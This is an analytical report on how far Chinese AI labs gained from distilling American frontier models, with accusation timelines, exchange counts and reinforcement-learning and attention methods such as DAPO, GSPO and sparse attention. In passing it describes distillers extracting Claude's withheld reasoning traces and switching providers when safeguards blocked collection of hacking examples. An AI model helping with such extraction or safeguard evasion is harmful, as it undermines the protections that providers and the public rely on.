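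Labs can also combine a teacher's corrections with ordinary rewards. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) did this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student and an 8-billion-parameter teacher. Running the teacher added some work to each step, but the student soon picked up the teacher's more concise way of reasoning and its attempts became shorter. After the early part of the run, each step took less time than in ordinary reinforcement learning. This method also needs the teacher's probabilities on text that the student has just written.

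Followers may therefore get more from a somewhat weaker model that they can run themselves than from a frontier model they can only query. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert expects the best open models to remain strong enough that labs won't need Claude or GPT as teachers. He suggests that open models may be easier to distill because researchers can modify them.

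Ordinary reinforcement learning has to be on-policy too, meaning that the model learns from its own attempts. Training on a rival's outputs can give a follower a better starting point, so it needs fewer reinforcement learning steps, but the follower still has to build the training environments and generate every attempt on its own chips.

### Stronger teachers, weaker students

A better model isn't always a better teacher. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that researchers have seen many cases where a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse, and called distillation "fundamentally a research problem".

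*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) paired many teachers with many students and found no simple rule for which teacher works best. Teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often produced worse students than QwQ-32B did. R1's traces often did little to improve a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, probably because they were too advanced for it, while a 4-billion-parameter teacher could be too weak for a 14-billion-parameter student. Traces from OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models often gave worse results, perhaps because their way of reasoning was too unlike the students' own. The last finding is some evidence against the idea that a Chinese lab can improve its own model simply by training it on Claude's outputs.

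The best teacher also depends on the stage of training. Mistral found in *Ministral 3* (2026) that its small models learned more in pre-training from Mistral Small 3.1 than from the much stronger Mistral Medium 3. After pre-training, they did better with the stronger Medium 3.1. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) also reports that making a teacher larger or training it for longer sometimes made the student worse in pre-training.

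These studies don't justify deliberately choosing a weak teacher. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 students and found that the advantages of a stronger teacher can outweigh the capacity mismatch. Much of this advantage came from the additional training data that stronger teachers made available. The paper recommends first checking that distillation improves the student at all, then preferring the better teacher when one is clearly better than the other.

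A follower therefore has to run experiments to find out which of a leader's outputs help, in what proportion and at which stage of training, and those experiments use compute too. Lambert suspects that Chinese labs have become very good at this because they are short of chips.

### A faster start or the engine of catch-up?

Anthropic says, in a statement that Interconnects quotes, that distillation lets competitors acquire capabilities "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost". Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* similarly argues that a stronger teacher replaces part of an expensive discovery process with cheaper learning, which shortens the last and most expensive stretch between a good base model and a near-frontier system. Sequoia is an investor arguing that American companies should have a lawful way to train on American frontier models, so it has a reason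 to stress how useful they are. Even so, it doesn't think distillation explains all of the Chinese labs' success with open models.

Lambert thinks distillation matters less than this. He accepts that a few hundred billion tokens of Claude's output could meaningfully improve a model, and that the boost can be massive for an ability a lab has no training process for yet. But he doesn't think distillation is crucial to what the Chinese labs can do after pre-training, or that its effect would be easy to measure in months of lag. He expected the controversy to fade once large-scale reinforcement learning became essential.

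Published recipes from 2026, which Interconnects lists stage by stage for several models, fit his account. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on coding, vision, reasoning and agentic tasks, in which the model uses tools over many steps. Z.ai trained GLM-5 with one stage of fine-tuning, then three of reinforcement learning for reasoning, agentic work and general ability. It also used distillation between the model's own stages. A rival's traces could have entered either model most easily during fine-tuning, before most of the reinforcement learning. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) finds distillation throughout the year's frontier recipes, including on-policy and self-distillation, so the term alone doesn't show whether a rival was involved.

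The two sides disagree largely about how hard it is to start reinforcement learning. In mathematics, even base models solve some competition problems, so it can begin almost at once. Repairing a large piece of software may take dozens of correct actions in a row, and a base model might never succeed in any number of attempts a lab could afford. In that case, a few thousand examples from a model that can already make such repairs would help a great deal.

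A follower without such examples can start with shorter tasks or collect its own model's rare successes. It can also pay programmers and scientists to write out how they solve problems, as leading American labs already do on a large scale, and China has plenty of people who could do that work. Human experts are slower and more expensive than a commercial model, so losing access to the model would raise the follower's costs but not stop it. After this initial stage, progress depends on things that copied traces don't provide, namely varied tasks, reliable checks and software that keeps long runs stable.

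For mathematics and other tasks that a program can easily check, training on a stronger model's outputs is therefore better described as "a faster start". For new kinds of agentic work, getting started may account for much of the cost, and nobody has published an experiment like DeepSeek's on those tasks. The advantage may be temporary. Lambert said in early 2026 that Claude was a uniquely good teacher of agentic behaviour, but he expected it to stand out less within months, as had already happened with mathematics.

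Benchmark data alone can't show how much of the Chinese labs' progress came from distillation and how much from their own engineering. SCSP, an American policy organisation that wants stronger protection against distillation, acknowledges this in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. tilmanr and Schaeffer call distillation's influence "plausibly significant", and single it out partly because they think it is easier to fix than the other ways Chinese labs benefit from the United States.

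### Can a student pass its teacher?

A teacher model that is right 60% of the time can supply a training set that is almost entirely right if the lab uses rejection sampling, which keeps only the answers that pass a check. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the usual view that a teacher's performance sets a ceiling on the student's. That is a reasonable expectation if the student copies everything the teacher writes, including its mistakes, but labs rarely train students that way.

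In DeepSeek's own results, DeepSeek-V3-Base fine-tuned on the 800,000 examples scored 78.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 74.0% for the model that had generated the reasoning examples, though the two were almost level on GPQA and LiveCodeBench. The student was the same size as the teacher and had learned only by imitation.

Further reinforcement learning can take a student beyond its teacher by a larger margin, because it rewards correct answers whether or not the teacher could have found them. Microsoft relied on this when it fine-tuned each new base model on an older model's traces and then continued reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet's lead over the larger Opus is a commercial example, although Anthropic had full access to both models. None of these cases involved copying a rival through a commercial interface, so they show that a student can surpass its teacher but not how often a follower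 will.

The White House, by contrast, said in a memorandum of 23 April 2026 that models built through unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original", but can appear comparable on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. The next day, Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer consistently true.

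Lebovic's main example is GLM 5.1, which critics accuse Z.ai of distilling from Claude Opus 4.6. GLM beat Opus on many public benchmarks, as the White House might have expected. But it also beat Opus on Lebovic's private test of ten hacking scenarios, in which a model has to find and exploit real vulnerabilities his team had discovered, including one that allowed an account takeover at a major American bank. The vulnerabilities weren't public, so Z.ai could hardly have trained its model on them. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which critics also say was distilled from Opus 4.6, regularly beat Opus on this test too. The previous large Qwen model had done badly on it despite good public scores, so the White House's description would have fitted that model.

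Ten scenarios in one field are a narrow basis for a general claim, and Lebovic doesn't make one. He notes that the newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both beat GLM 5.1, and that a small Qwen model which did well in some scenarios is no replacement for Opus. Opus may also have scored below its ability on some tasks because Anthropic trains its models to be careful about hacking. Nobody outside Z.ai knows how much of GLM 5.1's ability came from Claude. Either way, the memorandum's description of an inferior copy doesn't fit, because GLM 5.1 either surpassed its teacher model in this field or got its ability largely by other means.

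Later evidence better supports the White House's position. In late October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis revised its index of model ability, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks, harder reasoning and more private test questions. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a Chinese commentary on why American models have pulled ahead again, points out that a Kimi model that had ranked fourth in the world on the old version dropped markedly on the new one. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came twelfth with 47 points, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. 祁 thinks the new tests exposed a gap that older benchmarks had hidden.

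We would expect this if followers' models perform best on familiar tests, but distillation need not be the reason. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may be more closely fitted to particular benchmarks, but a lab can fit its model to benchmarks just as well through its own reinforcement learning. Lambert says that Chinese labs approach benchmarks in a way that makes them look somewhat closer to the frontier than they are, because they need the attention. American labs may also do better on the new index's long, difficult tasks because they can use more compute for training.

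## What have follower labs taken from frontier models?

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on what followers take. In September 2026 it said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had held more than 151 million exchanges with Claude over three months, each a request and its reply. OpenAI and the American government have made similar accusations, and Reuters found Chinese research papers that openly describe the practice. These sources make it hard to doubt that several Chinese labs have trained on a lot of text from frontier models, but they contain much less evidence of how much the text improved the labs' models.

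### The accusations by date

OpenAI made the first prominent accusation in January 2025, around the release of DeepSeek's R1. According to Interconnects, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting reasoning traces that OpenAI's models don't normally show to users. OpenAI renewed its complaint in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) attributes over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, evidently because it preferred the newest model it could get.

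In a memorandum of 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign entities, mostly based in China, of running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distil US frontier AI systems", as quoted by PC Gamer. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) also reported his warning that distillation can remove safeguards meant to keep a model's answers neutral and truthful. The State Department asked its diplomats by cable to raise the issue with other governments, according to TechRadar.

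*Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote to American senators in June, attributing 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba.

Three more accusations followed in September. On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six firms in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026): DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Two days later, Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave new counts and brought the number of labs the company had accused since February to seven. At the end of the month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

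The table compares Anthropic's February and September counts. The last column uses Lambert's assumption, from Interconnects, that each exchange held 10,000 to 25,000 tokens.

| Lab | February count | September count | Period of the September count | Tokens in the September count, on Lambert's assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 230 to 575 billion |
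| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 120 to 300 billion |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 34 to 85 billion |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 4 to 10 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | – | – |

Anthropic gave no count for the seventh lab, SenseTime. The periods differ so much that the table is a poor guide to which lab took the most overall. Alibaba's 151 million overlaps with the 28.8 million from June, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

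### What the accusers could see

Anthropic can see the requests, Claude's replies and the accounts behind them. It says it used network addresses and request metadata to attribute the February campaigns with high confidence, and that other companies that had seen the same actors confirmed some of the attributions. It says it also traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. That would be strong evidence of who sent the requests, but nobody outside Anthropic has checked it. SCSP also labels the counts as allegations by Anthropic that nobody has independently verified.

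Anthropic says that Alibaba turned Claude's reasoning into fine-tuning data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. A developer normally can't see what a rival does with its model's replies, but Anthropic may know this because some labs used Claude to build the systems that processed the data. SenseTime, for example, had Claude write its distillation pipeline and then launch and monitor training runs.

The dates don't quite fit Anthropic's account of Alibaba. Lebovic had already tested Qwen 3.6 Plus by 24 April, before the May-to-July period began, so none of the 151 million exchanges could have helped train that model. If Claude's reasoning did go into it, Alibaba must have collected the text earlier, and Anthropic hasn't said how much text Alibaba collected then.

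Anthropic also has an interest in how people read the numbers, because it competes with these labs and has long supported limits on chip exports to China. In its February post, it argued that the labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, so people are wrong to treat that progress as proof that the limits don't work. The counts show that the labs used Claude heavily, but they can't establish what share of the progress came from it.

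The agencies go further than Anthropic, describing distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. They may have intelligence that no company has, but their summary doesn't include the evidence for its conclusions. They say DeepSeek ran organised campaigns from at least 2024 to train V3 and R1, which contradicts what DeepSeek told *Nature*'s referees about R1. Even if the agencies are right about R1, it scored less than two points above R1-Zero on AIME, so the extra material can't have done much for its mathematics.

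*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports the findings of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Reuters did not have access to anyone's traffic. In a November 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for its smaller Qwen models. In a third project, the university and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for dividing programming problems among several AI agents.

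These papers are the best evidence that the practice exists, because they were written by the people doing it. But they describe research projects and small models, and developers rarely publish what went into a flagship model. Only the o1 project took answers from a reasoning model. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

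The government documents that Reuters found encourage distillation, mainly to make AI cheap enough for factories, but don't tell companies to distill American models. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed and said it was one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design, but neither they nor the official offered a measurement of its effect.

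### How the companies and China answered

The companies have said very little. None of the three labs that Anthropic named in February had replied publicly when TechInformed reported on the accusation. Alibaba gave Reuters no comment in November. It also hadn't responded to the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) was published. The article instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute on the AI industry, who called distillation a widely used way to compress models and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

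Most of the responses have come from the Chinese government. Its embassy in Washington called the April memo "pure slander". In September the Ministry of Commerce rejected the agencies' advisory as groundless (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). A spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American companies, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. A commentary from Fudan University interprets the American campaign as partly a domestic effort to unite Congress and the administration behind one agenda.

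Chinese officials were a little more flexible in private. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as standard practice but told American officials that they were open to acting against it when it amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no firm commitment.

The ministry has a point about American companies. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) reports that Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". So the charge that only Chinese labs do this is wrong, but they may still do it on a much larger scale, as Anthropic alleges.

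### From exchanges to training data

On Lambert's assumption, the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February contained about 160 to 400 billion tokens, nearly all in exchanges with MiniMax and Moonshot. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had about 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks a set ten times larger would be very reasonable. The February total would therefore be enough to improve a model noticeably after pre-training.

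DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges total 1.5 to 4 billion tokens. Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, yet Epoch AI estimated that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1. Training on a similar amount of text can apparently transfer much of a reasoning model's skill or make hardly any difference.

One reason is that the student models differed in what they could already do. R1's examples turned base models with no reasoning training into reasoning models, whereas by early 2026 DeepSeek had been building its own reasoning models for more than a year. Another reason is that DeepSeek used some of the exchanges to grade answers and some to write replies on politically sensitive subjects that would pass Chinese censorship, and neither use would teach a model to solve problems.

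Lambert's assumption may also be too generous. If Epoch AI's 4 billion tokens are the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek prepared for R1, the examples averaged about 5,000 tokens. At that length, DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude would total about 750 million tokens, less than a fifth of the set used to distill R1.

Exchanges in agentic work could be even shorter, because a coding agent usually sends a separate request for every step, and many of the replies are only a command or a small edit. If a typical task took 50 requests, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would cover 260,000 tasks. The three agencies write of "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which, taken literally, would mean about 1,000 tokens per exchange. Such a rough phrase is weak evidence, but it shows that the token totals in the table could easily be ten times too high.

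Alibaba's total is the hardest to explain. At $25 per million tokens, 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens would cost between about $38 million and $94 million. Alibaba could afford that, but it may have paid much less or received far fewer tokens. Its 151 million exchanges are also about 65 times the number of examples used to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Alibaba probably didn't fine-tune on all of them. It may have kept only the best, used some in mid-training, or made many of the requests to prepare other data.

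Many of the other labs' exchanges never became training examples either. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. It says Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

Anthropic attributes more than 3 million exchanges with Claude to Z.ai over ten days in June. Z.ai used most of them to clean up reasoning it had already collected, so counting every exchange as new reasoning would greatly overstate how much Z.ai obtained from Claude.

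Other gaps in the record, however, would lead it to understate how much labs took. Anthropic can count only the traffic it detects, and its figures leave out whatever labs took from OpenAI and Google. They also leave out text that labs bought. SenseTime's training data, for example, included other people's conversations with Claude bought from data vendors.

Even an exact token count wouldn't show how much the outputs helped the labs. The few thousand traces in R1's cold start took its base model to 59% on AIME, and the next hundred thousand of the same kind would have added far less. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation significantly improved models in the targeted areas with fewer exchanges than the labs collected, but it gives no scores. If that is right, much of the later volume may have been redundant, and halving it might hardly have hurt the labs.

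### How much of it was reasoning?

In February, general reasoning was a small part of what labs took. Anthropic listed it as a target only for DeepSeek, whose exchanges made up less than 1% of the total. MiniMax, which accounted for almost four-fifths of the exchanges, targeted agentic coding and tool use. Moonshot targeted those too, along with data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. It tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces only in a later phase.

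Some of DeepSeek's requests gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write reasoning that might have led to it. This text is useful for training, but it probably differs from a real reasoning trace because, with the answer already known, there is little reason to include the false starts and corrections that DeepSeek had wanted R1-Zero to learn on its own.

By the summer, reasoning had become a main target. Alibaba had Claude write out its reasoning before each answer, in the largest campaign that Anthropic has measured. Moonshot and DeepSeek sought Claude's original reasoning traces, which Anthropic normally withholds or summarises, and according to Anthropic they recovered some of them. Sokhansanj wrote in July that there was no evidence of distillers obtaining full private reasoning. If Anthropic's September account is accurate, that evidence now exists, and hiding the traces protects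 a leading lab less than it appeared to.

The reasoning Alibaba collected was mostly about software engineering, long multi-step tasks, and kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on AI chips. That choice fits the idea that copied examples help most with starting agentic training, but companies also want coding ability because customers pay for it.

Anthropic argues that the subject of the exchanges hardly matters, because general reasoning ability improves performance on nearly every task. It reports that distilled models became more capable in biology and hacking even when the exchanges contained little about either. A follower might therefore get better at mathematics from traces about software, but no published results show how large that gain would be for a lab that already trains its models on mathematics.

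Grading contributes less to reasoning. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Xiaomi all used Claude to judge answers. Lambert thinks it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek used this grading in a live reinforcement learning run, given how widely it had spread its access. DeepSeek was more probably experimenting or scoring examples in advance. Z.ai also had Claude filter training data and write tasks with solutions and tests. Writing these tasks is closer to building a reinforcement learning environment than to copying an answer. A follower can use one task to score many of its own model's attempts, so a count of exchanges may understate the task's value.

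Anthropic reports that, alongside the distillation, Alibaba used Claude to develop its internal infrastructure for building models, its reinforcement learning environments and new model architectures. This is ordinary help with research and does not involve training on Claude's text.

Anthropic says its defences have since reduced the data that labs can collect by 90% to 99%, based on early results. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports this figure from an October update by the company. The effect on followers will be easier to see in models that begin training after that date, although a lab can turn to another provider. When safeguards on Anthropic's Fable frustrated Z.ai's attempts to collect examples of hacking, its staff switched to another American lab's model and the older Opus 4.6.

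### Which labs rely on it most

Kevin Xu, who visited most of the leading Chinese labs in 2026, thinks the ones that distill do so because they are short of data. In Interconnected, he divides the labs into independent companies, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and those inside large technology firms, such as Alibaba's Qwen, Xiaomi's MiMo and ByteDance's Seed. Labs inside large firms can train on data from the rest of the business, but independent labs have no such source, so they can use a frontier model's answers as a quick substitute.

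The data is harder to buy in China than in the United States. Xu found no Chinese equivalent of the specialist firms that supply American labs, and one team told him the local vendors it had tried were unreliable and wasted its time. He considers this a market problem that money would solve fairly quickly, since labelling data needs little capital or technology.

When Xu wrote, about four months after the February disclosure, Anthropic had named only independent labs. He thought large firms might distill too but needed it much less. Anthropic has since attributed its biggest campaign to Alibaba and a smaller one to Xiaomi, so having a large parent company doesn't stop a lab from distilling. His explanation may still be partly right. Records of shopping or phone use contain few examples of an expert repairing software over several hours, and a large company can be short of such data. Consistent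 with this, Xiaomi took coding sessions between its customers and its own MiMo models, ran them through Claude, and used the results for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

ByteDance is an exception. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, forbade its researchers to distill rivals' models that year and accepted slower progress as a result. Several smaller labs that Anthropic has accused of distillation have since overtaken ByteDance. Stan calls ByteDance the one major Chinese lab that Anthropic hasn't accused. The September report didn't name it either, but that report also left out Tencent.

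ByteDance is a rich company that abstained from distillation and fell behind, which is some evidence that distillation helps. Zhang seems to have expected that it would. But ByteDance differs from its rivals in many other ways, including its priorities and staff, and the lack of an accusation doesn't prove that everyone in the company obeyed the ban. The case is consistent with distillation giving a real advantage, but it doesn't show how large that advantage is.

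DeepSeek's record is harder to reconcile with heavy reliance. Sokhansanj pointed out in July that DeepSeek had the smallest February count of the three labs yet made some of China's strongest models, which suggested that its distillation was no more than ordinary practice. Anthropic later reported 12.1 million exchanges in only two weeks, about 80 times the February count, which makes DeepSeek look far less restrained. But those exchanges came too late to explain its earlier success, because DeepSeek V4 was already among the models that Microsoft compared with its own in June, a month before the exchanges took place. If frontier models' outputs were essential to V4, DeepSeek must have got them from other providers or in traffic that Anthropic didn't report.

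## Which methods did follower labs originate?

Follower labs have published changes to GRPO that make reinforcement learning more productive and more stable, and forms of attention that reduce the compute needed for long reasoning. These methods are better evidence of how well a lab does its own research than a count of its exchanges with Claude, because a frontier model's answers don't reveal the algorithm that trained it or the architecture it runs on.

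### DAPO

In early 2025, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried to repeat DeepSeek's experiment of training Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning alone. With plain GRPO they reached only 30% on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek had reached 47%. *DAPO* (2025) suggests that DeepSeek left important details out of its R1 report, and complains that OpenAI concealed how it trained o1. The team corrected several faults in GRPO one at a time and called the result DAPO:

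| Training method, with each change added to the last | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore attempts that hit the length limit | 36 |
| Raise the upper limit of the clip | 38 |
| Penalise attempts gradually as they near the length limit | 41 |
| Weight every token equally | 42 |
| Replace problems that every attempt solved or every attempt failed | 50 |

Plain GRPO penalized any response that was cut off at the token limit, even if its reasoning was sound. Ignoring those responses during training helped immediately. The team then added a milder penalty that increased with length over the last 4,096 of the 20,480 tokens allowed.

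The clip usually limits the rise in a token's probability to 20% per batch, so a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one at 90% can still rise to near certainty. The model therefore increasingly picks tokens that were already likely, its attempts come out nearly identical, and it learns little from comparing them. DAPO raises the upper limit to 28%. Over ten batches, an unlikely token could then become about 12 times as likely, instead of 6 times.

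GRPO also averages over the tokens of each attempt before it averages over attempts, so a token in a 10,000-token attempt counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token attempt. Good long reasoning then gets too little credit and long rambling too little blame. DAPO instead averages over all the tokens in the group at once, maximising

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i |o_i|}\sum_i\sum_t \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\big)$$

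where $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in attempt $i$, and the ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ and advantage $A_i$ are the same as in GRPO. The team dropped GRPO's penalty for drifting away from a reference model, because a model that is learning to reason at length has to drift.

The largest gain came from the last change. As the model improved, it got more problems right on every attempt, and it learned nothing from those problems. DAPO keeps drawing new problems until the batch contains only ones the model solved on some attempts but not others.

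The total gain of 20 points is convincing, but the gains credited to individual changes are less so, because the team added the changes in only one order and a single point on AIME could easily be chance. The comparison with DeepSeek's 47% also slightly favors DAPO, because ByteDance trained only on mathematics while DeepSeek's run included programming and science. DAPO needed half as many training steps as DeepSeek, but some of its steps required extra attempts to fill the batch.

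### CISPO and GSPO

MiniMax ran into a more severe form of the clipping problem while building its M1 model. Words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often mark where a model reconsiders its approach, were rare in its base model. If one update doubles the probability of such a word from 1% to 2%, the word is far past the clipping limit, so GRPO excludes it from the remaining updates on that batch. MiniMax made 16 updates per batch, and DAPO's slightly higher limit didn't help enough.

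MiniMax's solution, CISPO, limits how much weight a token gets but never drops it. Each token contributes

$$\min(\rho_{i,t},\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t})$$

where training treats the first factor as a fixed number. The model can therefore go on learning from "Wait" at every update, although no single token can dominate. In a comparison on Qwen2.5-32B in *MiniMax-M1* (2025), CISPO matched DAPO's AIME 2024 score in half as many steps. MiniMax fine-tuned M1 on long reasoning traces before its reinforcement learning, so M1 isn't a case of reasoning without examples, but this comparison started from a base model.

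Alibaba's Qwen team was more concerned with training runs that collapsed. Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's sub-networks, or experts. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that each update to a 30-billion-parameter model changed about 10% of the experts handling the same text. A token's probability could then jump for reasons unrelated to learning, and GRPO's token-by-token ratios amplified the noise. Returning to an earlier checkpoint didn't rescue a collapsed run, as Microsoft later found too.

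Their method, GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole attempt, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s_i = \Big(\prod_t \rho_{i,t}\Big)^{1/|o_i|}$$

For example, if four tokens have ratios of 2, 0.5, 1.25 and 0.8, their geometric mean is 1, so the swings cancel out. GSPO then keeps or discards the whole attempt. It discarded about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, yet the model improved faster with the same compute and problems. Zheng and colleagues show this in training curves for one model but don't give a figure for the gain. They also used GSPO to train the Qwen3 models released at the time.

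*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that GSPO works because it applies a single correction ratio to the whole attempt, just as the reward applies to the whole attempt. That explanation may be wrong even though the method works. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) stopped using the ratio as a weight, kept only the rule for discarding attempts, and got nearly the same learning curves. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) argues that a single ratio also makes it harder to credit the particular tokens that mattered.

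DeepSeek kept GRPO and solved the problem differently. During training, it sends each token through the same experts that handled it when the model generated the attempt. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company has done this since its March 2025 model. The Qwen team had used essentially the same fix, which required extra memory and communication between chips, until GSPO made it unnecessary.

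### Latent and sparse attention

An ordinary language model uses an operation called attention to relate each new token to every earlier one, so doubling the length of a trace roughly quadruples the total computation for attention. The model also keeps a record of every earlier token, called the cache, in the chip's memory. A large cache limits how many attempts the chip can generate at once. Computation and memory use both matter a great deal in reinforcement learning, where a model may write millions of long attempts.

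DeepSeek introduced latent attention with its V2 model in 2024, before any reasoning model existed. *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) describes how the model compresses what it stores about each token into a short list of numbers. *GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu (Z.ai), reports that this list has 576 numbers per token in each layer, compared with 2,048 for the common alternative Zhipu tested. But Zhipu also found that latent attention needs more computation for each new token and lowered scores in its trials, for instance from 38.5 to 33.5 on a programming test. A change to the training method recovered most of that loss.

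Sparse attention, which DeepSeek added in V3.2, reduces the number of earlier tokens the model has to consult. A small component called the indexer first gives every earlier token $s$ a score for its relevance to the current token $t$:

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_j w_{t,j}\,\text{ReLU}(q_{t,j}\cdot k_s)$$

Here $q_{t,j}$ and $k_s$ are short lists of numbers describing the two tokens, $w_{t,j}$ is a weight, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The model then applies full attention only to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. At the end of a 128,000-token text, that is about one earlier token in 64. Total computation falls by much less than a factor of 64 because the indexer still has to scan every earlier token. Zhipu, which adopted the method for GLM-5, says it cuts attention computation on long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

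DeepSeek added the indexer to a finished model. It first trained the indexer to predict where the model's own full attention would fall, then trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens to adapt it to selective attention. The resulting model scored about the same as its predecessor on standard tests and four points higher on an independent test of reasoning over long documents. *GLM-5* reports that Zhipu needed only 20 billion tokens for the same adaptation.

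Zhipu's description of sparse attention as "lossless by construction" is too strong, because the indexer can miss a token that matters. In Zhipu's own tests on long texts, scores rose from 79.7 to 86.0 on one set of questions but fell from 66.3 to 63.0 on another. Still, the alternatives did worse. On a test of finding information in 128,000-token texts, a small Zhipu model lost 30 points when half its layers used only nearby tokens, while a different Zhipu model lost 0.35 points with sparse attention.

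In V4, DeepSeek combined selection with compression. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), some layers merge the records of several neighbouring tokens into one entry, then read only selected entries. Other layers merge many more tokens into each entry and read all the entries. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) also describes sharing one cache among several layers, which reduces the cache to 890 bytes per token, or under a gigabyte for a text of a million tokens.

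Other followers use linear attention, which replaces the growing cache with a running summary of fixed size. MiniMax uses a version called lightning attention in seven of every eight layers, and *MiniMax-01* (2025) notes that members of the MiniMax team first proposed it. Moonshot has also developed a hybrid that uses linear attention in only some layers. Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet, another version, in three of every four layers, but *dQwen3.5* (2026) credits it to an earlier paper by Yang and colleagues, so the Qwen team's contribution was applying it.

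The savings below come from the labs' own reports, except the figure for Qwen3.5, which comes from *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning in practice.

| Model | Compared with | Computation | Cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | DeepSeek-R1, writing 100,000 tokens | 25% | – |
| Qwen3.5 | a model with full attention in every layer | – | about 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2, at a million tokens | 27% | 10% |
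| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2, at a million tokens | 10% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | – | about 25% |

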